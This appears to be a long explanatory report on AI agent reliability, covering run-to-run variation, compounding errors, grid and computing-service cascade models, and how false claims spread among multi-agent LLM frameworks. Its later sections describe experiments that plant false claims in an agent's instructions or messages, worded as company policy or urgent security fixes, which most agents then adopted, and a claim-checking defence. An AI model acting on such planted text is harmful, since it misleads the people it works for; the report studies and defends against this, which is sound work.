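| Cosmetic differences in the environment on two of the three runs | GPT-5 45.4% → 41.6%; Claude 61.2% → 55.7%; Kimi 35.7% → 35.5% |
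| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 45.4% → 57.6%; Claude 61.2% → 67.3%; Kimi 35.7% → 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions, then two rounds of planning from earlier runs | GPT-5 57.6% → 65.1%; Claude 67.3% → 66.2%; Kimi 38.2% → 42.4% |

Removing randomness from the model helped two agents and harmed one, but made none of them fully repeatable. In this setting, Qwen3-VL succeeded on 29.3% of single runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks on all three runs. The two figures would have been equal if nothing had varied between runs. The remaining variation must have come from the desktop and its programs, or from numerical differences that the batch-invariant mode did not remove. Also giving the agents a fixed plan brought Qwen3-VL's pass^3 back up to 21.9%, close to where it had started, but lowered UI-TARS's to 16.9%, erasing most of its gain. OpenCUA's barely changed, at 18.8%.

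An ambiguous instruction has several reasonable readings, and an agent may choose a different one on each run. The researchers used the program that scores the tasks to rewrite the instructions so that they stated what would count as success, while trying not to give away the solution. The clearer instructions raised pass^3 for all three of the stronger models.

In another test, the agent had up to five retries, and after each failed attempt a second language model playing the user explained what was wrong. This raised Kimi's pass^3 from 35.7% to 63.4%. Telling the agent only that it had failed, with the same number of retries, raised it to 49.6%. The simulated user knew how the benchmark judged each task. With a payment agent, a real user may notice a mistake only after the money has left the account, when the agent can't simply try again.

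The researchers summarised what had worked and failed in earlier runs into a plan for later ones. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi, but Claude got worse after the first round and then almost recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for writing code led to changes that were hard for their automated judge of the earlier runs to detect, making its feedback incomplete. The method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded.

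These experiments do not establish that ambiguity matters more than randomness, because they tested deterministic computation on small open models and clearer instructions on much stronger ones. A strong model might gain more from determinism than the small ones did, or less. The causes also interact, because clearer wording can shift a model's probabilities so far towards one reading that a random draw hardly ever picks another.

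### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task often first differed within the first few per cent of the text. If an agent opens a different file first in one run, it gets different information, which shapes its next action, and it may end up trying a different repair in each run.

Two runs may word their opening thoughts differently and still make the same repair, so the first difference between them may not be the one that matters. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, offers some indirect support for the idea that early differences grow. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make, and least on simple operations in one application. On an expense-reimbursement task, two models, Opus and Qwen, had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not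 repeat it. A third model, Doubao, failed consistently, scoring 0.10 on all three runs.

Temperature 0 did not stop runs from diverging in the software-repair experiment, and it made one model much worse. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings. Some variation may help an agent get past an obstacle, as it helped Gray's retried processes at Tandem. To explain their own results, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent without randomness is less able to adapt when its surroundings change slightly.

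### Whether newer models are more consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times, then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool faults and changed data formats.

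They score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all or none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds on one or four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on two or three.

By this measure, consistency remained low even in the newest models. Success rates on τ-bench and GAIA rose steadily over the two years. A broader score, which also covers robustness and the accuracy of agents' confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in their approach. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

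High consistency alone does not make an agent useful. On Princeton University's online dashboard for the project, Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, completed only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for consistency because it mostly failed the same ones each time.

The study has some limits. The airline benchmark had only 26 usable tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, and that is few for comparing 15 models. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and a better one might make the same model more consistent. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, to exclude random sampling. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so those models' results may reflect sampling as well as other sources of variation.

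### A hundred steps at 99% each

An agent's chance of completing a long task depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them are repaired. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and every mistake ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People often use this calculation to argue that agents cannot do long tasks. But if the agent or its harness catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand has an unrepaired mistake, and the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

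| Steps | No mistakes caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

For long tasks, catching mistakes can matter more than a modest gain in accuracy. Without any checking, halving the error rate to 0.5% per step would raise the success rate on a 100-step task only to 61%.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that a mistake at one step does not affect the chance of a mistake at another. The experiments give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that it gets 99.9% of steps right on the easy tasks and 98.1% on the hard ones. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes 53% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because it finishes about 90% of the easy ones and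 15% of the hard ones.

Mistakes probably also cluster within a run. An agent that misunderstands its task at step 3 may get many later steps wrong for the same reason. Across 100 runs of 100 steps, a 1% error rate produces about 100 mistakes. If they fall at random, about 37 runs have no mistakes, but if they come in 20 bursts of five, about 82 runs have none. So for a given average error rate, the 37% figure is too low when mistakes cluster.

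The 90% figure may be too optimistic, because clustered mistakes can be harder to catch. Once the first payment agent has written that 9,000 euros are due, paying 9,000 euros is the correct next step, so a check that compares each step only with the one before it would approve the payment.

Neither the software-repair experiment nor the comparison of 15 models measured how often individual steps go wrong. To test directly whether mistakes are independent, researchers would have to mark each step of many long runs as right or wrong and see whether the mistakes cluster. Until someone does that for a particular agent, its success rate on complete tasks of the intended length is better evidence of its reliability than an estimate made by multiplying the success rates of single steps.

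### Replay without prediction

Determinism still helps an engineer investigate a failure. If the harness has recorded what every tool returned, a deterministic model lets the engineer replay the run exactly. The engineer can then reword the instruction and replay the run, knowing that any difference in the model's next output comes from the new wording and not from chance. Once the agent takes a different action, though, the recordings no longer show how its tools would have responded.

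The new wording may also have worked only by chance. Rabanser and colleagues had another model paraphrase each task five ways without changing its meaning. Several models did markedly worse on the paraphrased GAIA tasks, even though most handled simulated tool faults well. Customers and suppliers rarely use the same words twice, so even a deterministic agent could be hard to predict, like the doubling rule in the previous section.

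In the same study, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, since a low rating could warn users of a failure. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at giving lower ratings to the tasks they had failed.

Determinism also does not guarantee correct behaviour. Qin and colleagues note that a server could meet their formal definition of determinism and still produce different tokens from those the model should have produced, as long as it produced the same ones each time. Even if the server runs the model perfectly, the company still has to decide what a bare dollar sign means and put that decision into the agent's instructions.

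## How failures cascade through power grids, networks and computing services

Engineers and physicists modelled failures that spread from part to part long before anyone built AI agents. Their models describe several mechanisms, and a measure that protects against one can be useless or harmful against another.

The way to stop a failure from spreading also depends on what passes between the parts. The wrong payment to the Toronto supplier spreads as information, so a check against the invoice would stop it. Failures can also spread through load. If two agents share the invoices and one stops, the other gets all of them and may fall behind even if it makes no mistakes. Spare capacity would help the remaining agent, but checking figures would not. Control actions can also spread a failure, when one component switches off, restarts or changes another. A faulty monitoring program could suspend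 payment agents that were working correctly.

### Branching: how many failures each failure causes

The simplest model counts failures and ignores how they happen. Each failure directly causes a random number of others, m on average, and each of those causes m more on average. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied this process in the 1870s to explain why family surnames die out. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

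1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

The total is 5 at m = 0.8 and 20 at m = 0.95, so a small rise in m near 1 makes the average cascade much larger. At exactly 1, every cascade eventually dies out, but the average size is infinite. Above 1, some cascades continue until they run out of components.

The table assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counting independent rare events.

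| m | Expected total | First failures that cause no others | Cascades that never die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | None |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | None |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | None |
| 1.2 | Infinite | 30% | 31% |

At m = 0.95, cascades average 20 failures, but about 70% stop at five or fewer. A small number of very large cascades raise the average. An operator who had seen only a few dozen cascades might easily conclude that they were always small.

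The branching model leaves out the physics of the grid, but it can approximate models that include some of it. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) extends a model by Dobson and colleagues in which each failed power line adds the same small load to every surviving line. Suppose a grid has 1,000 lines, with spare capacities spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit, and each failure adds 0.0008 units to every surviving line. Each failure then overloads about 0.8 more lines, so m is about 0.8.

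A single value of m is not enough when failures of different kinds cause one another. Suppose each agent failure causes an average of 0.5 further agent failures and 0.6 tool failures, while each tool failure causes 0.5 tool failures and 0.6 agent failures. Each failure then causes 1.1 others on average, so some cascades will keep growing. A team that counted only agent failures would measure 0.5 and wrongly expect cascades to end quickly. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) gives the general rule that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages replaces m.

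### Thresholds: when one failed neighbour is not enough

Some components can withstand one failed neighbour but not several. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) gives each node a threshold, which is the share of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. Watts meant the rule to cover fads and social norms as well as infrastructure failures.

In a mesh of ten agents, each agent has nine neighbours. Suppose an agent fails once at least 20% of its neighbours have failed. One failed agent is only 11% of any other agent's neighbours, so the failure doesn't spread. Two failed agents are 22%, so the other eight all fail at once. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing on its own in a given hour, exactly one does so in about 9% of hours. Two or more fail on their own in about 0.4% of hours, which brings down the whole group.

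In larger and sparser networks, one failure can start a cascade. If nodes fail once 20% of their neighbours have failed, a node with five or fewer neighbours fails as soon as one of them does. Watts called such nodes vulnerable. Nodes with six or more neighbours survive the first failure, so a cascade starts among the vulnerable ones. If the vulnerable nodes form small, scattered groups, the cascade usually ends inside one group. If they form one large cluster, the cascade can spread through all of it, and the surrounding nodes may then fail too because each has several failed neighbours.

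This is why cascades can be both rare and very large. Suppose only 1% of the nodes in a network touch a vulnerable cluster big enough to bring down the rest. Then 99% of random failures do almost nothing. A tester who disabled 50 randomly chosen nodes one at a time, restoring the network after each, would have about a 60% chance of never seeing a large cascade.

Large cascades occur only in networks that are neither very sparse nor very dense, as *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains. In a very sparse network, failures have no route from one region to another. In a very dense one, a single failure is too small a share of any node's neighbours to make that node fail. By contrast, a disease that can pass through a single contact spreads more easily as people have more contacts. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the same boundary for both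 cases, one divided by the average number of neighbours. An epidemic can spread only if its infection rate is above this value, while a threshold cascade can spread only if its threshold is below it.

Adding links between agents could make a group safer if each agent needs to hear a false claim from several sources before accepting it, and more dangerous if each agent believes the first message it gets.

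The calculated boundary does not guarantee safety either. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) simulated networks with 10,000 nodes and found that cascades sometimes spread through the entire network well inside the region where the theory predicted none, because failures could pass from one vulnerable cluster to another.

### Load shifting and the blackout of August 2003

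When a line in a power grid fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines. Suppose four identical lines share 300 megawatts equally, so each carries 75. Each can carry up to 90, a margin of 20%. If one line fails, the other three must carry 100 each, so they fail too. If six lines shared the same 300 megawatts, a 20% margin would be just enough to withstand the loss of one.

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, applied this idea to whole networks. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load L is the number of such paths that pass through it. Its capacity is

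C = (1 + α)L,

where L is the load before anything fails and α is the safety margin. After a failure, traffic takes new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the process repeats.

Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, losing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while losing a random node usually did little. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, losing the most heavily loaded one shrank the largest connected part of the network by more than 20%. In a network where every node had three links, no cascade occurred even when nodes could carry only 5% more than their normal load. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, again with capacity for twice the normal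 load, removing one heavily loaded node reduced the largest connected part to less than half its original size.

These results apply more to uneven networks in general than to any particular grid, because electricity spreads over all available routes according to their electrical properties rather than following the shortest path. With either kind of flow, the next overload may be far from the last failure. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used Motter and Lai's model to show that an engineer cannot judge the effect of losing a link by looking only at its surroundings. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) reports that outages tend to spread to near neighbours on a graph of which outages influence which others, not on a map of the physical grid.

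The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost four major transmission lines in an hour.

| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency limit | Immediate cause |
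|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with an overgrown tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Contact with an overgrown tree |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Contact with an overgrown tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis-Star | About 120% | A protective relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

The first three lines failed before reaching their limits, so Motter and Lai's rule does not explain those failures. Each loss pushed power onto the remaining lines, which grew hotter and sagged lower, but the task force blames the trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Load shifting explains more of what came next. Power that could no longer reach Cleveland and Akron on the major lines moved to smaller ones, one of which carried up to 180% of its normal limit before it failed. When the smaller lines failed, power moved back to Sammis-Star.

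The loss of the Sammis-Star line set off the wider blackout, and control actions then caused much of its spread. A relay disconnects a line when it detects the high current and low voltage of a short circuit, but a severe overload can produce the same readings. Many of the key lines lost in the next five minutes had relays that were also set to detect faults well beyond the line's own end. These relays disconnected overloaded lines, which accelerated the cascade and left operators less time to react. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Automatic protection disconnected many generators to prevent damage to them, which also removed power that customers needed.

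FirstEnergy's operators had already missed their best chance to prevent this because they had bad information. Their alarm software failed at 14:14, before any of the four lines failed, and for over an hour nobody in the control room realised. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report problems, but the operators discounted the calls because their own screens showed nothing wrong. At the regional coordinator, an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for a monitoring tool while fixing it, and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

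The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. After the line failed, the cascade moved too fast for anyone to stop. It ended partly because disturbances weaken with distance and partly because areas with more high-voltage lines could absorb the surges. The north-east's separation from the rest of the grid also helped end it, because no more power could flow between them.

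### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other. A node works only while it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network and its partner works. The 2003 blackout in Italy motivated the model, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017).

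Suppose six power stations stand in a line in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6, their control computers are linked in the order 4–5–6–1–3–2, and station 2 breaks down.

| Step | What fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 2 and computer 2 | The computer loses its power |
| 2 | Station 1 and computer 1 | Station 1 was connected to the others only through station 2 |
| 3 | Computer 3 and station 3 | Computer 3 was linked only to computers 1 and 2 |

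Stations 4, 5 and 6 and their computers survive, so each network loses half its nodes. On its own, the power network would have lost only two stations, and losing computer 2 alone would not have cut off any other computer.

The effect is larger in big networks. A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected group until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes. For an interdependent pair of such networks, Buldyrev and colleagues' formula puts the limit at about 39%. The pair also fails with less warning. In a single network, the connected group shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the pair, about 31% of the nodes are still working just before the critical point and almost none just after it.

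Interdependence between two networks also removes the advantage of well-connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and if that node fails, the hub fails too.

In the model, every node depends on exactly one partner and has no backup. A control computer with a battery, or a station that staff can run by hand, would break the loop. In Ohio, the alarms failed before the major lines did, so the loop did not start the trouble.

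### Overload that sustains itself

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that outlasts its trigger, like the one at AWS. The most common form is a retry storm, in which programs resend unanswered requests and keep the service too overloaded to respond.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 attempts a second and normally receives 800 requests a second. If a user's program gets no answer within two seconds, it retries, up to twice. The service queues up to 5,000 attempts, drops any beyond that, and cannot detect when a program has stopped waiting.

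A fault now halves the service's capacity for a minute, so the queue grows by 300 attempts a second. After a little over three seconds, the queue holds 1,000 attempts, which take two seconds to process, so answers start to arrive too late. The programs try again, each request turns into three attempts, and the queue fills.

| Stage | Capacity per second | Attempts per second | Answers that arrive in time |
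|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Fault, with retries at their peak | 500 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Fault repaired | 1,000 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Operator admits only 300 new requests per second | 1,000 | At most 900 | 0 at first, then 300 |
| Normal traffic returns | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

After the repair, a full queue still takes five seconds to clear, so the service runs at full speed but processes only attempts whose senders stopped waiting three seconds earlier. It can stay like this indefinitely under a load that it handled easily before the fault. If the operator admits only 300 new requests a second, the queue shrinks by at least 100 a second. After about half a minute, answers arrive within two seconds again, the retries stop, and the operator can readmit normal traffic.

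The retry storm lasts because the service wastes its capacity on abandoned attempts. If it could reject excess attempts without using any capacity and answer the rest promptly, it would complete 1,000 useful requests a second and soon catch up despite the retries.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a limit below which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone:

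safe load = normal capacity ÷ largest possible amplification.

Here, two retries per request can triple the work, so the safe load is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. No load would be safe if retries were unlimited. To make 800 requests a second safe, the operator could raise the capacity above 2,400 or limit retries to a fifth of the original requests, for at most 960 attempts a second.

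Companies often choose to run systems above the safe load because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. Requests then time out, so the cache cannot refill.

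"Metastable Failures in the Wild" identifies 21 metastable failures, which persist after their trigger is gone, from hundreds of public incident reports, and describes another from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs triggered about 45%, and operators deliberately reduced the load in over 55%. The outages lasted up to 73 hours. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Some of these figures rely on judgement because the reports lacked detail. They also do not show how common such failures are overall, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages.

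Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the attention to metastable failures but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated their novelty, because similar failures were already known in control engineering, health care and operations research. These failures are still difficult to predict. *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), written partly by AWS employees, argues that a large service has too many possible settings to test unless models and simulators first narrow them down. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states.

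### What an operator of agents could measure

All of these models need numbers, and an operator of agents could get some of them much more easily than others.

| Mechanism | What the operator must know | Whether the operator could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | How many failures each failure directly causes | Roughly, if someone traces enough errors to their sources |
| Thresholds | Who receives whose output, and how many wrong inputs each agent withstands | Recorded links, yes; thresholds only by experiment |
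| Load shifting | Normal loads, capacities, and where work goes after a failure | Yes for the operator's own systems, but rarely for a model provider's |
| Interdependence | Which parts of each system need the other, and which have backups | Partly, because suppliers may have dependencies they do not disclose |
| Self-sustaining overload | Capacity, load, timeouts and the largest number of retries | Mostly, with load tests and limits on retries |

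Load is the easiest to measure because computers already count requests, queues and timeouts. A conventional program retries as often as its code allows, but in an agent the model may also call a failed tool again on its own. If the model makes three calls, the harness tries each call three times, and the tool's own software sends each of those three times, one request becomes 27 attempts. This would cut the safe load of the service in the example from 333 requests a second to 37. Only the harness can firmly limit the model's repeated calls.

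Estimating m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, takes more data than most operators are likely to have. If an operator traced 100 agent failures, it would expect about 80 direct consequences at m = 0.8 and 95 at m = 0.95. Either count would typically vary by about nine or ten by chance, so 100 failures would hardly be enough to distinguish the two values, even though the expected size of a cascade differs by a factor of four. With 1,000 failures the difference would be clear, but by then the operator might have changed the model or its instructions.

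The harness can log messages between agents, but the log will miss influence that passes through a shared document unless it also records who read and edited the document. Thresholds are probably the hardest to measure. An agent's resistance to a false claim may depend on the wording, the sender and the run, so a threshold measured for one message might not apply to the next.

There is also no clear sign when information is wrong. FirstEnergy's lines were either carrying power or not, and the task force could work out the order of events from relay records. The payment agents' logs, however, would show only two successful steps.

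## How errors spread, or get corrected, among language-model agents

Researchers who study errors among agents cannot rely on logs to show that an amount is wrong, so they plant a false claim and look for it in later messages, or check every agent's output against a list of facts. In some experiments, a single planted claim reached every agent in the group, but in others, each agent's answer contained fewer unsupported claims than the one before it.

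### When an agent adopts a false claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a false claim as a kind of infection. It follows one claim at a time through a group of agents, for example the false claim that a program needs a certain version of a software library. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count. By this definition, the second payment agent adopts the misreading of the dollar sign when it pays 9,000 euros, even if the payment order never mentions US dollars.

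Two numbers describe how the claim moves. The transmission probability, b, is the chance that an agent holding the claim gets a given recipient to adopt it in one round of messages. The recovery rate, d, is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it before the next round, for instance because a tool contradicts it. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim now, the probability that it holds the claim in the next round is

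(1 − d)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − bsⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i receives. The first term is the chance that the agent already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it does not hold the claim but at least one sender convinces it. One convincing message is enough, as with a disease, whereas some of the nodes in Watts's threshold model needed several failed neighbours.

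While few agents hold the claim, the rule simplifies, and the claim spreads if

b × ρ > d.

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the topology, which measures how strongly the links feed messages back into the group. If every agent starts with a score of 1, and at each step its new score is the sum of the scores of the agents it hears from, then in the long run the scores grow by a factor of ρ per step.

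| Topology of ten agents | What happens to the scores | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | All reach 0 after ten steps | 0 |
| One-way ring | All stay at 1 | 1 |
| Star with messages in both directions | Grow ninefold every two steps | 3 |
| Mesh | Grow ninefold every step | 9 |

In a mesh of four agents, each agent hears from the other three, so the spectral radius ρ is 3. Xie and colleagues estimated b = 0.37 and a recovery rate of d = 0.025 from a mesh of five agents. With these values, b × ρ in the mesh of four is 1.11, more than forty times the recovery rate. If one agent (25% of the group) starts with the claim, the rule gives the expected share of agents holding it as 52% after one round, 76% after two and 89% after three.

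At this recovery rate, b would have to fall below about 0.8% to prevent early growth. Better recovery alone would not be enough. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (d = 1), the condition for early growth would still hold because the agents would keep passing the claim back to one another.

### Where the growth condition misleads

A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so it never meets the condition, but errors still travel down it. Xie and colleagues built a chain of five agents, each reading only the output of the one before it. After five rounds, an average of 92% of the agents had picked up the planted text.

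The condition concerns whether a claim can keep growing round after round, which requires a loop that returns it to earlier agents. A chain has no loop, but it still carries the claim forward once. At the chain's estimated transmission probability of 0.92, a claim held by the first agent would have about a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of reaching the fifth, even with a single attempt at each handoff. The two payment agents also form a chain with a spectral radius of zero, and the wrong amount still reaches the bank.

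In topologies with loops, a claim can meet the condition for spreading without doing much harm. In one test on a star of four agents, a defence that checked messages between them cut the claim's estimated growth factor in the early rounds from about 1.65 to 1.12. A factor above 1 means the claim should still spread, but only 18% of agents held it by the end, compared with 80% without the defence. Agents usually finish a job after a limited number of rounds, so slowing a claim's spread can be almost as good as stopping it.

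The estimates for b and d in the mesh and the chain also come from an artificial case. The planted text was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained that exact codeword. An agent has little reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so these values measure how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they believe a false claim. The researchers also fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve.

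Xie and colleagues later fitted the same model to runs with real false claims. The average squared error was 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points. They call the growth condition a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated measure of risk.

### One planted claim in six frameworks

In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used six open-source software frameworks for building groups of agents. They set up three or four agents in each, with roles such as coder and reviewer. They then altered the instructions of the agent that first received the group's work, adding an outdated notice that a data source had moved.

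In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents adopted it. The claim moved one step at a time along chains and reached every agent in a mesh within three messages. Several groups included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

Placing the seed in the first agent's instructions made adoption more likely. Developers train models to follow such instructions closely, and the instructions stay in place for the whole job, so the agent had little chance of recovering. The experiment therefore shows how far a false claim can spread once one agent is committed to it, but not how often an agent would commit to a false claim that it read in an ordinary document or came up with itself.

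The seed's position in the topology also mattered. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two frameworks arranged as stars, a seed in the hub infected every agent, while a seed in one worker produced infection rates of only 16% and 10%, respectively. In a group of four, a single worker that adopted the claim would account for 25%, even if it convinced no other agent. If these rates count all the agents, as in the main experiment, the seeded workers often left the claim out of their output, perhaps because the hub didn't give them anything to do.

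Next, the researchers inserted false claims as ordinary messages. They presented each claim in three ways and ran each combination of framework, task type and presentation 60 times.

| Presentation of the claim | Share of runs in which it affected the final result |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Usually near zero, but 47% for MetaGPT on mathematics problems |
| Company policy, or something an administrator had verified | 85–100% in five frameworks, 32–52% in CrewAI |
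| Urgent security fix | 77–100% in five frameworks, 33–47% in CrewAI |

A change in wording alone could therefore make the difference between almost no runs failing and most of them failing. This limits what the growth condition can predict, because b depends on how a statement is worded as well as on the agent and framework. A value of b measured with a plain statement would badly underestimate how far the same statement would spread if it were presented as company policy. An attacker can choose the more persuasive wording, but an honest agent might also use it by writing "verified" next to a figure that nobody has checked.

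The comparison also shows that topology alone does not determine how vulnerable a system is. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, yet claims presented as policy or security fixes affected at least 98% of LangGraph's runs and at most 52% of CrewAI's. Xie and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how each framework routes and coordinates messages.

They also measured the effect of intervening late. An intervention at the second step came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. They describe this as growing resistance to correction. But contaminated rounds accumulate while nobody intervenes, so the count indicates how much work may need redoing, not whether agents become harder to convince.

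### Checking claims between agents

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose leaves the topology unchanged and checks each message before delivering it:

1. A language model splits the message into separate factual claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the checker returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.
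4. The checker handles uncertain claims according to its setting. The light setting sends them on with a warning label, the balanced setting investigates those from influential agents such as hubs, and the strict setting investigates all of them.

A limit on rewrites keeps two agents from getting stuck in a loop. If a sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the checker removes the claim and sends the rest. The researchers tested the checker in three frameworks and compared it with self-review and two existing defences.

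| Defence | Final results free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Claim checker, light | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checker, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim checker, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

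The ranking changes considerably in the column for usable results. AGrail and the control of agents' turns kept most false claims out of the final result, but often by preventing the group from finishing the job. Self-review produced more usable results than either, though an operator who measured only infections would have thought it far worse.

Detecting a false claim also did little good unless the checker could block it. When the researchers disabled blocking but kept the rest of the strict version, only 3% of runs stayed free of the claim, about the same as the 2% with no defence. This version still used about 35,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as with no defence.

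The checker succeeded partly because it could check claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves, on tasks with known answers. The payment agents have no such record of what the Toronto supplier meant by a dollar sign. A checker with access to the invoice could still help by flagging "US dollars" as unsupported and making the agent ask.

The results varied even on suitable tasks. In LangGraph, the strict version kept only 77% of runs free of claims presented as security fixes. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the checker.

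### Errors that shrink along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied the mistakes that models make without anyone planting them. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split each answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning content that is false or unsupported by the evidence.

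| | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

In the three-agent chains, the last error score was about 64% of the first, so errors diminished along the chain. But accuracy also fell, which is surprising if the agents were mainly correcting mistakes. The researchers traced individual claims from one agent to the next to find out why.

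| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 35.2% |
| Kept the unsupported claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or removed a claim that had been correct | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning | 1.6% |

Agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims and made only 7% worse. But part of the improvement came from deletion, which lowers the score whether or not the reader needed the information. The scoring method may add to this effect because it partly measures how closely a claim resembles a reference fact, so a true detail missing from the reference list can count against an answer. A chain of agents that removes such details would then appear to correct errors.

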